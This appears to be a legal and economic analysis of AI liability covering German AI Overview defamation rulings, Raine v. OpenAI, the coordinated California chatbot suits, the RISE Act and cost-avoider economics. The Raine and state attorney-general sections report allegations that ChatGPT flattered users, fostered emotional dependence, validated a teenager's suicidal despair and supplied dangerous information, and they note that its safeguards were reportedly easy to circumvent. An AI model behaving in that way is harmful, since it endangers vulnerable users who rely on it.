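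Errors rare enough for readers to tolerate can still harm many people mentioned in the answers. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, calculates that a 10 percent error rate across five trillion searches a year would mean about 16,000 wrong summaries per second. The true number must be lower, because not every search produces an overview. Most errors are harmless, but some are very serious. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google because an AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

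Google's concern about the effect on useful warnings is reasonable. Fraudsters can also send lawyers' letters, and a company that faces a large fine for each mistake may remove accurate warnings too. Customers had complained about the Munich publishers, although the judges found that these complaints concerned poor service rather than hidden subscriptions. The court may have left room for a compromise. It considered whether Google has to check an overview only after a complaint, but did not need to decide because the publishers had complained twice.

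### Other German rulings

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled in Google's favour (LG Berlin II, 2026). A perfume company had objected to AI answers that named its brands alongside cheaper imitations. The court held that Google was not using the trademarks itself. It wrote that a reasonably attentive user recognises the AI text as a new format for search results, even without a disclaimer, and that Google does not steer the text's content.

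*KI Flash* (2026), a comparison of the two rulings by the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that they do not necessarily conflict. The Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, and the AI had largely repeated what the linked pages contained. In the Munich case, the AI had invented the connection that caused the harm. These differences explain the results, but the judges' descriptions of the same product are still hard to reconcile. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* objects that Google chooses the model, its settings and the way it structures answers. This is a good objection, but Google can choose a model without choosing to name a particular perfume.

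The question the Berlin judges answered about users was also narrower than the one in Munich. A reader may know that Google does not sell perfume, or that software wrote a summary, and still not know that a particular accusation is false.

Other courts have moved closer to Munich's position. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as converging on the same principle, but it leaves out Berlin and so slightly overstates the courts' agreement. The Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may settle some of the disagreement.

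In September 2026, the Aachen Regional Court applied the Munich reasoning to AI Mode, a Google feature that answers questions at greater length. Pfitzer (2026) explains in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor, who learned of this only from a colleague. He wrote to Google the same day, but Google refused to act, and a lawyer's letter also failed. The judges remarked that Google could have found the mistake by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI.

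That remark may be too optimistic about AI as a fact-checker, but the doctor had very little control. Google's system writes a new answer for each search, so he could not have known what strangers were reading about him. Pfitzer, a lawyer, advises people in this position to save screenshots with the search terms, date and time, because they may not be able to reproduce the answer later.

### Who can check, at what cost, and who is hurt

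The two groups of cases suggest that whether users should have a duty to check an AI's answer depends on who is able to check it, how much effort checking takes, and whether the person who checks is also the one who suffers from an error.

| Situation | Who can check | What checking takes | Who is hurt by an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer cites a case | The lawyer, and partly the developer | About a minute to look it up, longer to read it | The client, the opponent and the court |
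| A person without a lawyer cites a case | The same, but the person may not know how | The same steps, with less skill | Mainly that person |
| A customer asks an airline's chatbot about fares | The airline, and sometimes the customer | A comparison with the airline's own rules | The customer |
| A reader sees an overview about a company | Google, and sometimes the reader | A comparison with several linked pages | The company |

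Lawyers do not always suffer much from an error, so professional duties and sanctions give them a reason to check. No comparable rule could sensibly apply to everyone who uses a search engine. It would be absurd to fine a reader for failing to investigate a bookshop, and the bookshop has no contract with potential customers that would let it ask them to investigate.

The airline example comes from a Canadian case that Schneier discusses. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a discount after travelling, but the airline refused to pay it. The airline said he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. This argument was better than Google's, and closer to the misuse defence that OpenAI raises in *Raine v. OpenAI*, because the customer was both the user and the person harmed. But the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's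 website against another. The airline, as the deployer, knew its own rules and could have tested the chatbot against them.

People who represent themselves in court are the most difficult case. They account for 885 of the US decisions in Charlotin's database, considerably more than lawyers do. They sign their own filings, and their opponents have to deal with their false citations just as they would with a lawyer's. A judge can reasonably expect them to find out whether a case exists, especially after a warning. But some of them use a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer, and they may not know where to look or how to understand what they find. A chatbot that looked up each citation before displaying it would protect them better than another notice telling them to check important information.

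## Chatbots and vulnerable users: the misuse defence in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In November, OpenAI responded that Adam had misused the chatbot and broken its terms of use. As in the Air Canada case, the user was also the person harmed, so his own conduct could reduce or defeat the claim. But a teenager in a mental-health crisis may be unable to step back and judge a conversation the way a traveller can check a chatbot's answer against the fare rules.

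### How terms of use become a defence

In court, a company may rely on a clause in its terms that limits what it owes, or argue that the user's breach of those terms, rather than its product, caused the harm. If a jury finds both at fault, the breach may also increase the user's share of the fault. California uses "pure" comparative fault, so a larger share would reduce the compensation but not rule it out.

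According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, OpenAI cited terms that restricted use by people under 18 and prohibited content about suicide and self-harm. Under those terms, users also accepted that they used ChatGPT at their "sole risk" and agreed not to treat its output as their only source of truth.

The limit on liability is probably the weakest of these arguments. California law generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and manufacturers normally cannot use a contract to escape strict liability for injuring a consumer. The terms matter more as evidence that Adam did something he had agreed not to do.

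The warning that ChatGPT may get facts wrong also doesn't address the Raines' main complaint, which is that the chatbot validated their son's despair and kept him talking. A teenager could understand that chatbots make things up and still be vulnerable to such responses.

### What the Raine family claims

The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, contains seven claims. Four are for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are for unfair business practices, wrongful death, and harm that Adam himself could have sued over if he had lived.

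The design claims concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The family alleges that OpenAI designed it to make users emotionally dependent by remembering personal details, imitating human empathy, flattering users, prompting them to continue and being available at all hours. They say it drew Adam away from his relatives and gave him dangerous information when it should have ended the conversation.

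They also allege that OpenAI twice relaxed its instructions for conversations about self-harm:

| Date | OpenAI's instructions to ChatGPT, according to the family |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Refuse outright |
| 8 May 2024 | Let users feel heard, never change the subject or end the conversation, and do not encourage self-harm |
| 12 February 2025 | Take extra care and try to prevent imminent harm (self-harm no longer counts as "disallowed content") |

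The family says Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The timing does not prove that the February change caused the increase, because he may have turned to the chatbot more as his condition worsened. The 2024 instructions had a reasonable purpose, since a flat refusal can leave a person in crisis feeling rejected. But if the family's description is accurate, the instructions gave the chatbot no way to end a conversation that had become dangerous.

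The failure-to-warn claims depend on what OpenAI knew and what it told users. In a blog post on the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. An ordinary user could not have known this, and a general course on AI would probably not have mentioned it. A parent who knew might have paid more attention to how long a child spent with the chatbot.

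### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. In a passage quoted by Futurism, it attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Many readers were shocked that OpenAI blamed a dead teenager for breaking its rules. Lawyers tend to list every available defence at this stage because they may lose the right to raise one they leave out, but OpenAI still chose to include this one.

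The company also denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. Carrier Management reports that, according to OpenAI, Adam had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that people had ignored his requests for help. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and people he trusted. The company filed the full conversations under seal, so the public cannot check whether either side has quoted them fairly.

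Adam's history matters to causation. If he would have died even without using ChatGPT, OpenAI did not cause his death. But a defendant is generally liable for harm it causes even if the injured person was unusually vulnerable, so an existing vulnerability would not excuse OpenAI if ChatGPT contributed substantially to his death.

The referrals are good evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards often worked as OpenAI intended, but they are also evidence that its software responded to signs of danger more than 100 times while the conversations continued. George McGee's 23 Autopilot strikeouts raised a similar problem for Tesla, because a long record of ignored warnings makes the user look careless but also suggests that the company needed something stronger than warnings.

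The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". That is a strong reply to the argument about the terms of use, but a weaker one on causation, which depends on the whole record of the conversations and on the rest of Adam's life.

### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the misuse

Under California law, misuse completely defeats a strict liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, which makes it the sole cause of the harm. The manufacturer has to prove this. Standing on a chair to change a light bulb is a misuse of the chair, for example, but every chair maker should expect it. A user's carelessness can still reduce the compensation if the misuse was foreseeable. (EU law also expects designers to plan for foreseeable misuse.)

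OpenAI can't easily argue that conversations about suicide were unforeseeable, because it had banned them in its usage policy and, according to the family, had written instructions for handling them. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI published the estimate after Adam's death, so it doesn't prove what the company knew earlier, but it shows that such conversations were not extraordinary.

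OpenAI could argue more narrowly that it expected distressed users but not users who deliberately bypass its safeguards. This would be more convincing if bypassing the safeguards took unusual skill. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that state attorneys general describe some of them as easy to circumvent.

Adam's age matters because courts usually compare a child's behaviour with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience. A jury could therefore find less fault in a 16-year-old than in an adult who did the same thing. OpenAI could also easily have foreseen that teenagers would use ChatGPT. Adam first used it for geometry and chemistry homework, and OpenAI claimed age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app. It would be odd to let a company market an app as suitable for 13-year-olds and then expect those users to read its terms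 as adults would.

His mental state also matters to causation. Courts have traditionally tended to treat suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. They make exceptions, for example where the defendant caused a mental condition that left the person unable to resist the impulse. A person in that condition may also be unable to follow a warning they understand. In the petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers for other plaintiffs argue that chatbots' humanlike mannerisms are "foreseeably harmful to vulnerable users".

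A company can foresee that some users will be vulnerable without knowing what any one user intends. OpenAI is also defending a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned. This argument is strongest when a user conceals a plan, but Adam's parents allege that he repeatedly told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts.

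### The coordinated California cases

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that twelve California lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', proceed together as JCCP 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. Their suit was the oldest, but the order paused it with the others until a judge was assigned to all twelve.

At a hearing in July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge, Ethan Schulman, that the number of lawsuits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, and by December there were 33 cases.

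None of these reported rulings decides whether Adam's misuse is a valid defence. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written early in the proceedings, notes that the court had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the earlier suit over a chatbot's design, settled before the court decided such questions. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), a federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause a separate suit over two deaths, but he did not decide who was at fault.

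The most important open question in the California cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls it a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. The families would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Either way, OpenAI could argue that a user was partly at fault.

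Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a California court that considered Facebook more like a service, and a federal court that examined each of a platform's features separately. The court in *Garcia* treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. Examining features separately seems sensible for ChatGPT too, since its memory and age checks are parts of its design, while an individual reply looks more like advice or speech.

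### The state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting its products as safe, particularly to parents, when they were not. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent, and collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says its protections for young people lead the industry.

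The misuse defence should be less useful against the states. A deception claim depends mainly on whether OpenAI misled the public, and a teenager's breach of the terms does not affect whether the company's advertising was accurate. OpenAI could still cite its warnings to show that its overall message was not misleading. The dispute would then resemble the one over Autopilot, in which Tesla relied on its on-screen agreement and critics pointed to its advertising.

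The states can also seek changes that would protect people who never sue. An individual case ends with a judgment about one person's conduct, and many settle before a court considers design.

### Jutla and Pierre on AI literacy

Psychiatrists have had a similar argument about responsibility. In 2025, Joseph Pierre of the University of California, San Francisco, and three colleagues described a woman who came to believe that a chatbot was helping her communicate with her dead brother. They suggested that seeing chatbots as superhuman or godlike might be a risk factor for such delusions, and that better AI literacy might help prevent them.

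Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, objected in a letter to *Innovations in Clinical Neuroscience* in early 2026. He pointed out that, by Pierre's own account, the patient had long experience with language models and a good understanding of how they worked. Researchers have known since the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum built the simple chatbot ELIZA, that people readily attribute a mind to a program that converses in text. Jutla argued that even people who understand how such programs work do this.

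Jutla also blamed marketing. Altman has said that talking to ChatGPT is like talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject, and Jutla saw almost mystical imagery in several companies' logos. A user who trusts a chatbot like an oracle is likely to keep paying for it. Jutla therefore thought that reverence for chatbots predictably results from how companies design and sell them, and he worried that talk of AI literacy shifts responsibility from developers to users. He compared this to the gambling industry, which steered research and policy towards problem gamblers and away from its own practices.

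This patient's case shows that understanding the technology is not always enough, as Qazi and colleagues found with AI-trained physicians. But one case cannot show that literacy is useless, because people whom it protected would not have become case reports, and this patient had also slept very little and was taking a prescribed stimulant. The gambling comparison is a useful warning about who benefits from focusing on the individual. It does not show that Pierre and his colleagues had neglected developers, since Jutla acknowledged that they had called for regulation and safer products.

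In his reply, Pierre agreed that developers should make chatbots less flattering, train them to recognise signs of mental illness and strengthen their safeguards. But he thought users should also avoid losing themselves in long conversations or treating a chatbot as a god. He compared AI to tobacco and guns, products for which he believes consumers and manufacturers should share responsibility for preventing harm. He noted that companies in those industries had often improved safety only after regulation or class actions.

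Pierre doubted that AI companies would do better unprompted. When OpenAI released GPT-5, a less flattering model, in August 2025, many users complained. He inferred that the qualities that endanger some people also make chatbots popular with many others. OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers within days, which supports his point. But in April 2025, months before the Raines sued, OpenAI had withdrawn an especially flattering update within days, which is some evidence against it. Users had publicly mocked that update, though, so keeping it might have been bad for business too.

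The two psychiatrists agree about most of the remedies but differ in emphasis. Pierre's position makes practical sense for a doctor, who can advise a patient today but cannot redesign ChatGPT. Jutla's objection matters more for lawmakers and judges, who can require companies to change their products. If lawmakers and judges accept that companies will not act and respond mainly by educating users, companies will bear less responsibility the less they cooperate.

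### What OpenAI changed

After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents limit how their teenagers use ChatGPT and receive an alert if the system detects possible distress. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would estimate users' ages and give the under-18 version to anyone whose age was in doubt.

These changes show that OpenAI had design options beyond telling users to be careful. They do not prove that the company was legally at fault for not adopting them sooner, or that they would have saved Adam. They also have drawbacks. For example, an alert may be a false alarm, or may reveal private thoughts to a parent who is contributing to the user's distress.

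California courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. The state's supreme court has held that this rule does not apply to strict product liability claims. The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product could therefore also affect whether a jury hears about the parental controls, and for what purpose.

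OpenAI may argue that no one can identify a safer design for a system whose replies were not written in advance. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, head of the rival developer Anthropic, as saying that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. That could make it hard to identify the defect behind a single reply. It is much less of an obstacle to proposing parental controls and alerts as safer designs, because they do not require anyone to explain the model's choice of words. The family also claimed that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

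A more recent case raises doubts about whether the changes were enough. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, months after OpenAI introduced the parental controls. His family alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. OpenAI may dispute this, and no court has examined the evidence yet.

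His father, Charbel Habib, told reporters that the family had never worried about the technology. Educating parents might help in such cases, because a parent who knows the risks can act when a child in crisis cannot. But parental controls protect only children whose parents know about them and set them up. Age estimation, if it works, can also protect children whose parents don't know about the danger.

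## The RISE Act, and what shifting liability does to spending on safe design

OpenAI introduced parental controls after the Raines sued. The lawsuit may not have been the reason, but the timing fits an old idea in economics that companies spend more on safety when they expect to pay for the harm their products cause. If so, a law that moves liability from developers to users should make developers spend less on safer design. The RISE Act, a bill in the US Senate, would remove much of developers' liability when licensed professionals use their AI, in exchange for more information about how the AI works.

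### What the bill would change

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced S. 2081 on 12 June 2025. Under the bill's text, U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, a developer that meets certain conditions would be immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. A learned professional is someone who:

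- has specialised education, training, knowledge or skill
- holds a licence or similar authorisation from a state or federal authority
- owes clients a duty of care and must follow professional and ethical standards
- exercises independent professional judgment when using tools, including AI.

Physicians, lawyers and engineers would usually qualify, but the last condition could put a developer's immunity in doubt. In the hospital example, the patient's lawyer could argue that the developer has no immunity because nobody can exercise independent judgment using a screen that leaves out the patient's weight. The bill does not specify whether it is enough that a professional was supposed to exercise judgment.

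To gain immunity, a developer must publish two documents before releasing the product and keep them up to date. The model card describes the training data, the tests, the results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards against errors. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the system prompt (text the model receives before the user's first question) and the guidance for people who rate its answers during training. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the uses it suits.

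The developer has 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way the product fails. Under the bill's text, a developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity only if the missing update causes harm after the deadline. VentureBeat (2025) reported the rule without this condition, saying that a developer loses its immunity if it misses the deadline.

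The immunity covers ordinary carelessness, including false output whose harm a reasonable developer could have foreseen. It does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work, so it would not affect a case like the Raines'.

If the developer of the dosing system knew that the system sometimes confused pounds with kilograms, and disclosed this without changing the screen, it would probably be immune unless a court considered that reckless. If the developer had never discovered the problem, it would have had nothing to disclose. The bill therefore gives developers little reason to look for new failures, since finding one starts the 30-day clock. It partly offsets this by requiring model cards at least as rigorous as those of other companies in the industry, which would make it harder to get away with very little testing.

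The bill has not advanced. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), compiled by a law firm, still listed it as "Introduced" on 3 August 2026. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a page from the American Institute of Physics, shows no co-sponsors and no action since the day Lummis introduced it. The bill's effective date, 1 December 2025, has passed, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

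### Lummis's case and the objections

Lummis said the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI", according to her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). Her office argued that developers can face lawsuits even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment in tools for professionals. Under the bill, professionals would remain responsible for their advice, as medical boards already expect of physicians, but would have the information to choose their tools well.

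The RISE Act would serve professionals better than a disclaimer. The bill's findings treat understanding AI as a duty professionals already owe their clients, and its conditions would make developers supply some of what professionals need to meet it.

VentureBeat reported that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised Lummis's office on the draft, tentatively endorsed the bill but had three reservations. He worried that a company could keep its specifications secret by giving up the immunity, that 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and that companies might black out too much. The first reservation matters more for transparency than for safe design, because a company that gave up the immunity would still have to pay for harm.

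In 2023, before the RISE Act was introduced, Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, criticised federal efforts to hold physicians liable for harm from AI, according to AAPM's *AMA President Criticizes Federal Efforts to Hold Doctors Liable for AI Shortfalls* (2023). The bill would not give physicians a new duty, but it would often remove the other main defendant, the AI developer.

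The bill also leaves open who would cover the developer's share of a loss when the developer is immune and pays nothing. Suppose a patient loses $1.5 million and a jury thinks the developer was 60 percent at fault and the hospital 40 percent. Some states let juries assign fault to an immune party. The hospital would then owe $600,000, and the patient would never recover the other $900,000. In a state that divides the loss only among parties who can be sued, the hospital might owe all of it.

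Other members of Congress want to increase developers' liability instead. The AI LEAD Act would make it easier to sue developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI. The senators argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent harm.

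### An example with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show how that incentive works. Suppose an AI product causes an average of $100 of harm per user. A safer design costs the developer $30 per user and prevents 60 percent of the harm. Training costs the user's employer $15 and prevents 10 percent. With both, training prevents 10 percent of the remaining $40 of harm.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
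|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Training alone | $15 | $90 | $105 |
| Safer design alone | $30 | $40 | $70 |
| Both | $45 | $36 | $81 |

The safer design alone has the lowest combined cost for everyone. Training alone is worse than doing nothing because it costs $15 and prevents only $10 of harm.

The developer, however, compares the cost of the design with its own savings. If it has to pay for 60 percent of any harm, the safer design saves it 60 percent of $60, or $36. That is more than the design's $30 cost, so the developer builds it. If the developer has to pay for only 30 percent, the design would save it only $18, so it does not build it. The savings equal the cost when the developer's share is 50 percent.

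Now suppose a new law requires training, and courts respond by cutting the developer's share from 60 to 30 percent. The total cost rises from $70 to $105 per user, but the developer's cost falls from $54 ($30 for the design and $24 for its share of the remaining harm) to $27. Everyone else's costs rise from $16 to $78, which includes the training.

The training could also affect the developer's decision even if its share stayed the same. Trained users suffer only $90 of harm, so the safer design prevents $54 of it instead of $60. A developer that pays for 55 percent of the harm would save $33 without the training and $29.70 with it, so it would build the design only if users were untrained. This effect is small and matters only to a developer that was already nearly undecided. The larger danger is that courts will reduce the developer's share because users have had training.

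With better training, the safer design in this example is no longer worth its cost. If training costs $5 and prevents 60 percent of the harm, training alone brings the total down to $45. Adding the safer design would cost another $30 but prevent only $24 more harm, raising the total to $51, so a law that required the design would waste $6.

In this version, users should bear some of the loss. Training costs $5, and a user who pays for more than about 8 percent of the harm saves more than that by training, while a user who pays for none of it has no financial reason to train. A lawyer's duty to look up citations is probably like this version, while the annual cybersecurity course at UC San Diego Health looks more like the first version.

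### Calabresi and Shavell on who should pay

Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a judge, developed the idea of the cheapest cost avoider in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff proposed that courts should place the loss on whichever party is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. This spares the court from working out which precautions are worthwhile, because whoever has to pay will do so.

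The cheapest cost avoider is the developer in the first version of the example and the user in the second. For most AI products, the developer is also better placed to make the comparison, because it sees failures across all its customers. But the approach works less well when both sides should take precautions. If the training in the first version cost $3 instead of $15, using both precautions would be cheapest, at $69. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would build the design, but users would have no financial reason to train. If users had to pay for all of it, they would train, but the developer would save nothing by building the design unless it could charge more for it.

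Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this problem, in which both parties can take care to prevent harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies his work to AI agents and concludes that any party that would bear none of the loss will tend to spend too little on preventing it. In its example, which resembles the pharmacist's position, a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step may be liable, while the designer of the memory or search component that caused the error is not. The EU's new product liability directive explicitly covers software, so the paper's claim that no jurisdiction has deliberately allocated liability for such failures is too strong.

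Sharing the loss does not solve the problem by itself. If training costs $3, a user who pays for half the harm saves only $2 by training after the developer has built the safer design, so the user has no financial reason to train. Each side needs to receive the full benefit of its own precautions, and splitting the loss by a fixed percentage cannot give both sides that.

### Whether courts can set the right standard for both sides

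Negligence law can solve this problem in theory. Under a simple negligence rule, a court that knew the numbers would decide that reasonable care includes a $30 design that prevents $60 of harm. A developer would build the design because it would then spend $30 and owe nothing, instead of owing $100. Users would bear the remaining $40 of harm, so they would spend $3 on training that saves them $4.

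This is a strong objection to the claim that AI literacy mandates weaken developers' incentives. If the developer has to meet its own standard whatever users know, training users does not excuse it from meeting that standard. Even comparative fault becomes less of a problem, because building the safer design would free the developer from all liability instead of only reducing the harm it is partly liable for. A developer found 40 percent at fault would owe $40 without the safer design, which is more than the design costs, so it would build it. In the earlier calculation, it would have built the design only if its share of fault was more than 50 percent.

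The objection depends on courts knowing enough to set the standard. A judge has to estimate what a safer design would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented, and the developer usually has the best evidence on both. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs had to hire a forensic expert to recover data from the crash. A court that underestimates how much safer the design could have been will set the developer's standard too low, and may then expect users to take more care to compensate.

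The objection also fails if too few victims sue. If successful claims covered only a quarter of the harm, a careless developer would owe $25 per user, less than the cost of the safer design. Many people harmed by an AI system's advice may never find out that the advice was wrong, or that a professional used AI.

The RISE Act would weaken the objection further, because courts could no longer hold developers who qualified for immunity to reasonable care. Courts could still punish recklessness, but a developer can fall well short of reasonable care without being reckless. The argument that courts can balance both sides' duties therefore supports keeping ordinary negligence law rather than replacing it with immunity.

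### Informed buyers

Developers who aren't liable can also have a reason to make safer products, because customers who understand the danger may pay more for safety. AI literacy could then strengthen that incentive.

In the first version of the example, suppose the developer pays for 30 percent of the harm and a hospital that buys the product pays for the other 70 percent. The safer design costs the developer $30 but saves it $18, so it needs to charge only $12 more. The design would save the hospital $42, so a hospital that understood the risk would pay the extra $12, and the developer would build the design even though its own liability was low.

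If the hospital thought the risk was a quarter of its true level, it would value the safer design at $10.50 and refuse to buy it. Training that raised its estimate to half the true risk would raise that value to $21, and the hospital would buy it. This is probably the best economic argument for AI literacy. It is also a good argument for the RISE Act's disclosure rules, because a buyer needs to know which product is safer. A general course on AI errors might only make a hospital suspicious of every AI product.

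*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) reviews theoretical research on when product liability is useful because buyers' demand alone is not enough to make companies invest in safety. Buyers may underestimate a risk or be unable to observe it. The customers who value a product most may also have the most accidents. Intense competition can reduce what a company gains from protecting its reputation.

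A company may also choose the wrong safety features. Galasso and Luo (2023) point out in *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation* that some features attract buyers, while others mainly protect the company from lawsuits. A disclaimer costs almost nothing and may help in court, so a developer may prefer it to a safer design that buyers cannot recognise.

The argument from informed buyers is weakest when the victim is a third party. The Munich publishers had bought nothing from Google, and Naibel Benavides and Dillon Angulo had no say in which car George McGee bought. If the 70 percent of the harm that the hospital paid for in the example falls on strangers instead, and the buyer doesn't have to compensate them, even a perfectly informed buyer saves nothing by paying $12 more. A developer can't rely on buyers to pay it out of decency, though some would.

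Making the buyer liable to strangers can restore the incentive only if the buyer can afford to pay. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005), Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier argued that consumers with enough money should normally pay for the harm they do with a product, and that the manufacturer should often cover the shortfall when they have too little. Most drivers could not pay the damages for a death themselves, and their insurance may cover only part of the amount.

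Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The RISE Act's immunity, by contrast, does not depend on who was hurt. If an engineer used AI to design a bridge for a city and the bridge collapsed, the people on it might be unable to sue the AI developer, even though they had never hired the engineer or seen the model card.

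### Evidence from medical devices

Nobody has yet measured how liability affects spending on AI safety, and most of the relevant large studies concern medical devices. The US Supreme Court created a partial test of something like the RISE Act in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which protected manufacturers from certain state product liability claims if their devices had passed the Food and Drug Administration's most rigorous review.

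Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals then rose in high-risk product categories compared with low-risk ones. Physicians' treatment decisions also changed in ways that suggested liability had shifted towards them. Companies and physicians evidently responded to the change in who would have to pay. The rise in approvals does not show that the devices were less safe, and patients may have benefited from having more of them. But these devices had passed a demanding official review, whereas the RISE Act would only require developers to publish documents.

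To see what happens when manufacturers do face lawsuits, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and compared product categories with and without major litigation. During a lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, the defendant became about 40 percent less likely to apply to introduce a new product in the affected category. Competitors in the same category slowed down about half as much. Other categories showed no slowdown, and new product introductions recovered from about the second year after the litigation ended.

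The devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits appeared to be safer. They had fewer reported injuries and deaths, and these made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Galasso and Luo warn that they did not know how many patients used each device, so fewer injuries could partly reflect less use. Another sign of a shift towards safety was that the companies filed a larger share of safety-related patents during the litigation, although this effect disappeared afterwards.

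From 1999 to 2019, the Food and Drug Administration let the makers of about 100 kinds of device report many problems in summaries that the public could not see. The same study found that publicly available reports were associated with more lawsuits, but these hidden reports were not. This is a problem for the RISE Act, which would make developers publish their products' failures but remove many of the lawsuits that publication might lead to. Its supporters can reply that developers would publish much less without immunity.

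Evidence from cases where users are liable is more favourable to the bill. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Physician liability and medical innovation*, studied US states that capped the damages patients could win for pain and suffering. Under a cap, inventors filed about 14 percent fewer patents for medical instruments. The decline was larger in specialties with frequent malpractice claims, such as surgery. Galasso and Luo argue that physicians who fear lawsuits want instruments that reduce the risk of an accident, which gives inventors, some of whom are physicians themselves, a reason to develop them.

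If that is right, keeping physicians liable for AI errors could create demand for safer AI. But the manufacturers in that study could also be sued, so the study does not show that holding users liable would be enough if developers were immune. Patents also measure invention rather than patient safety. Many physicians cannot choose their hospital's AI system, so their demand for a safer one has less effect.

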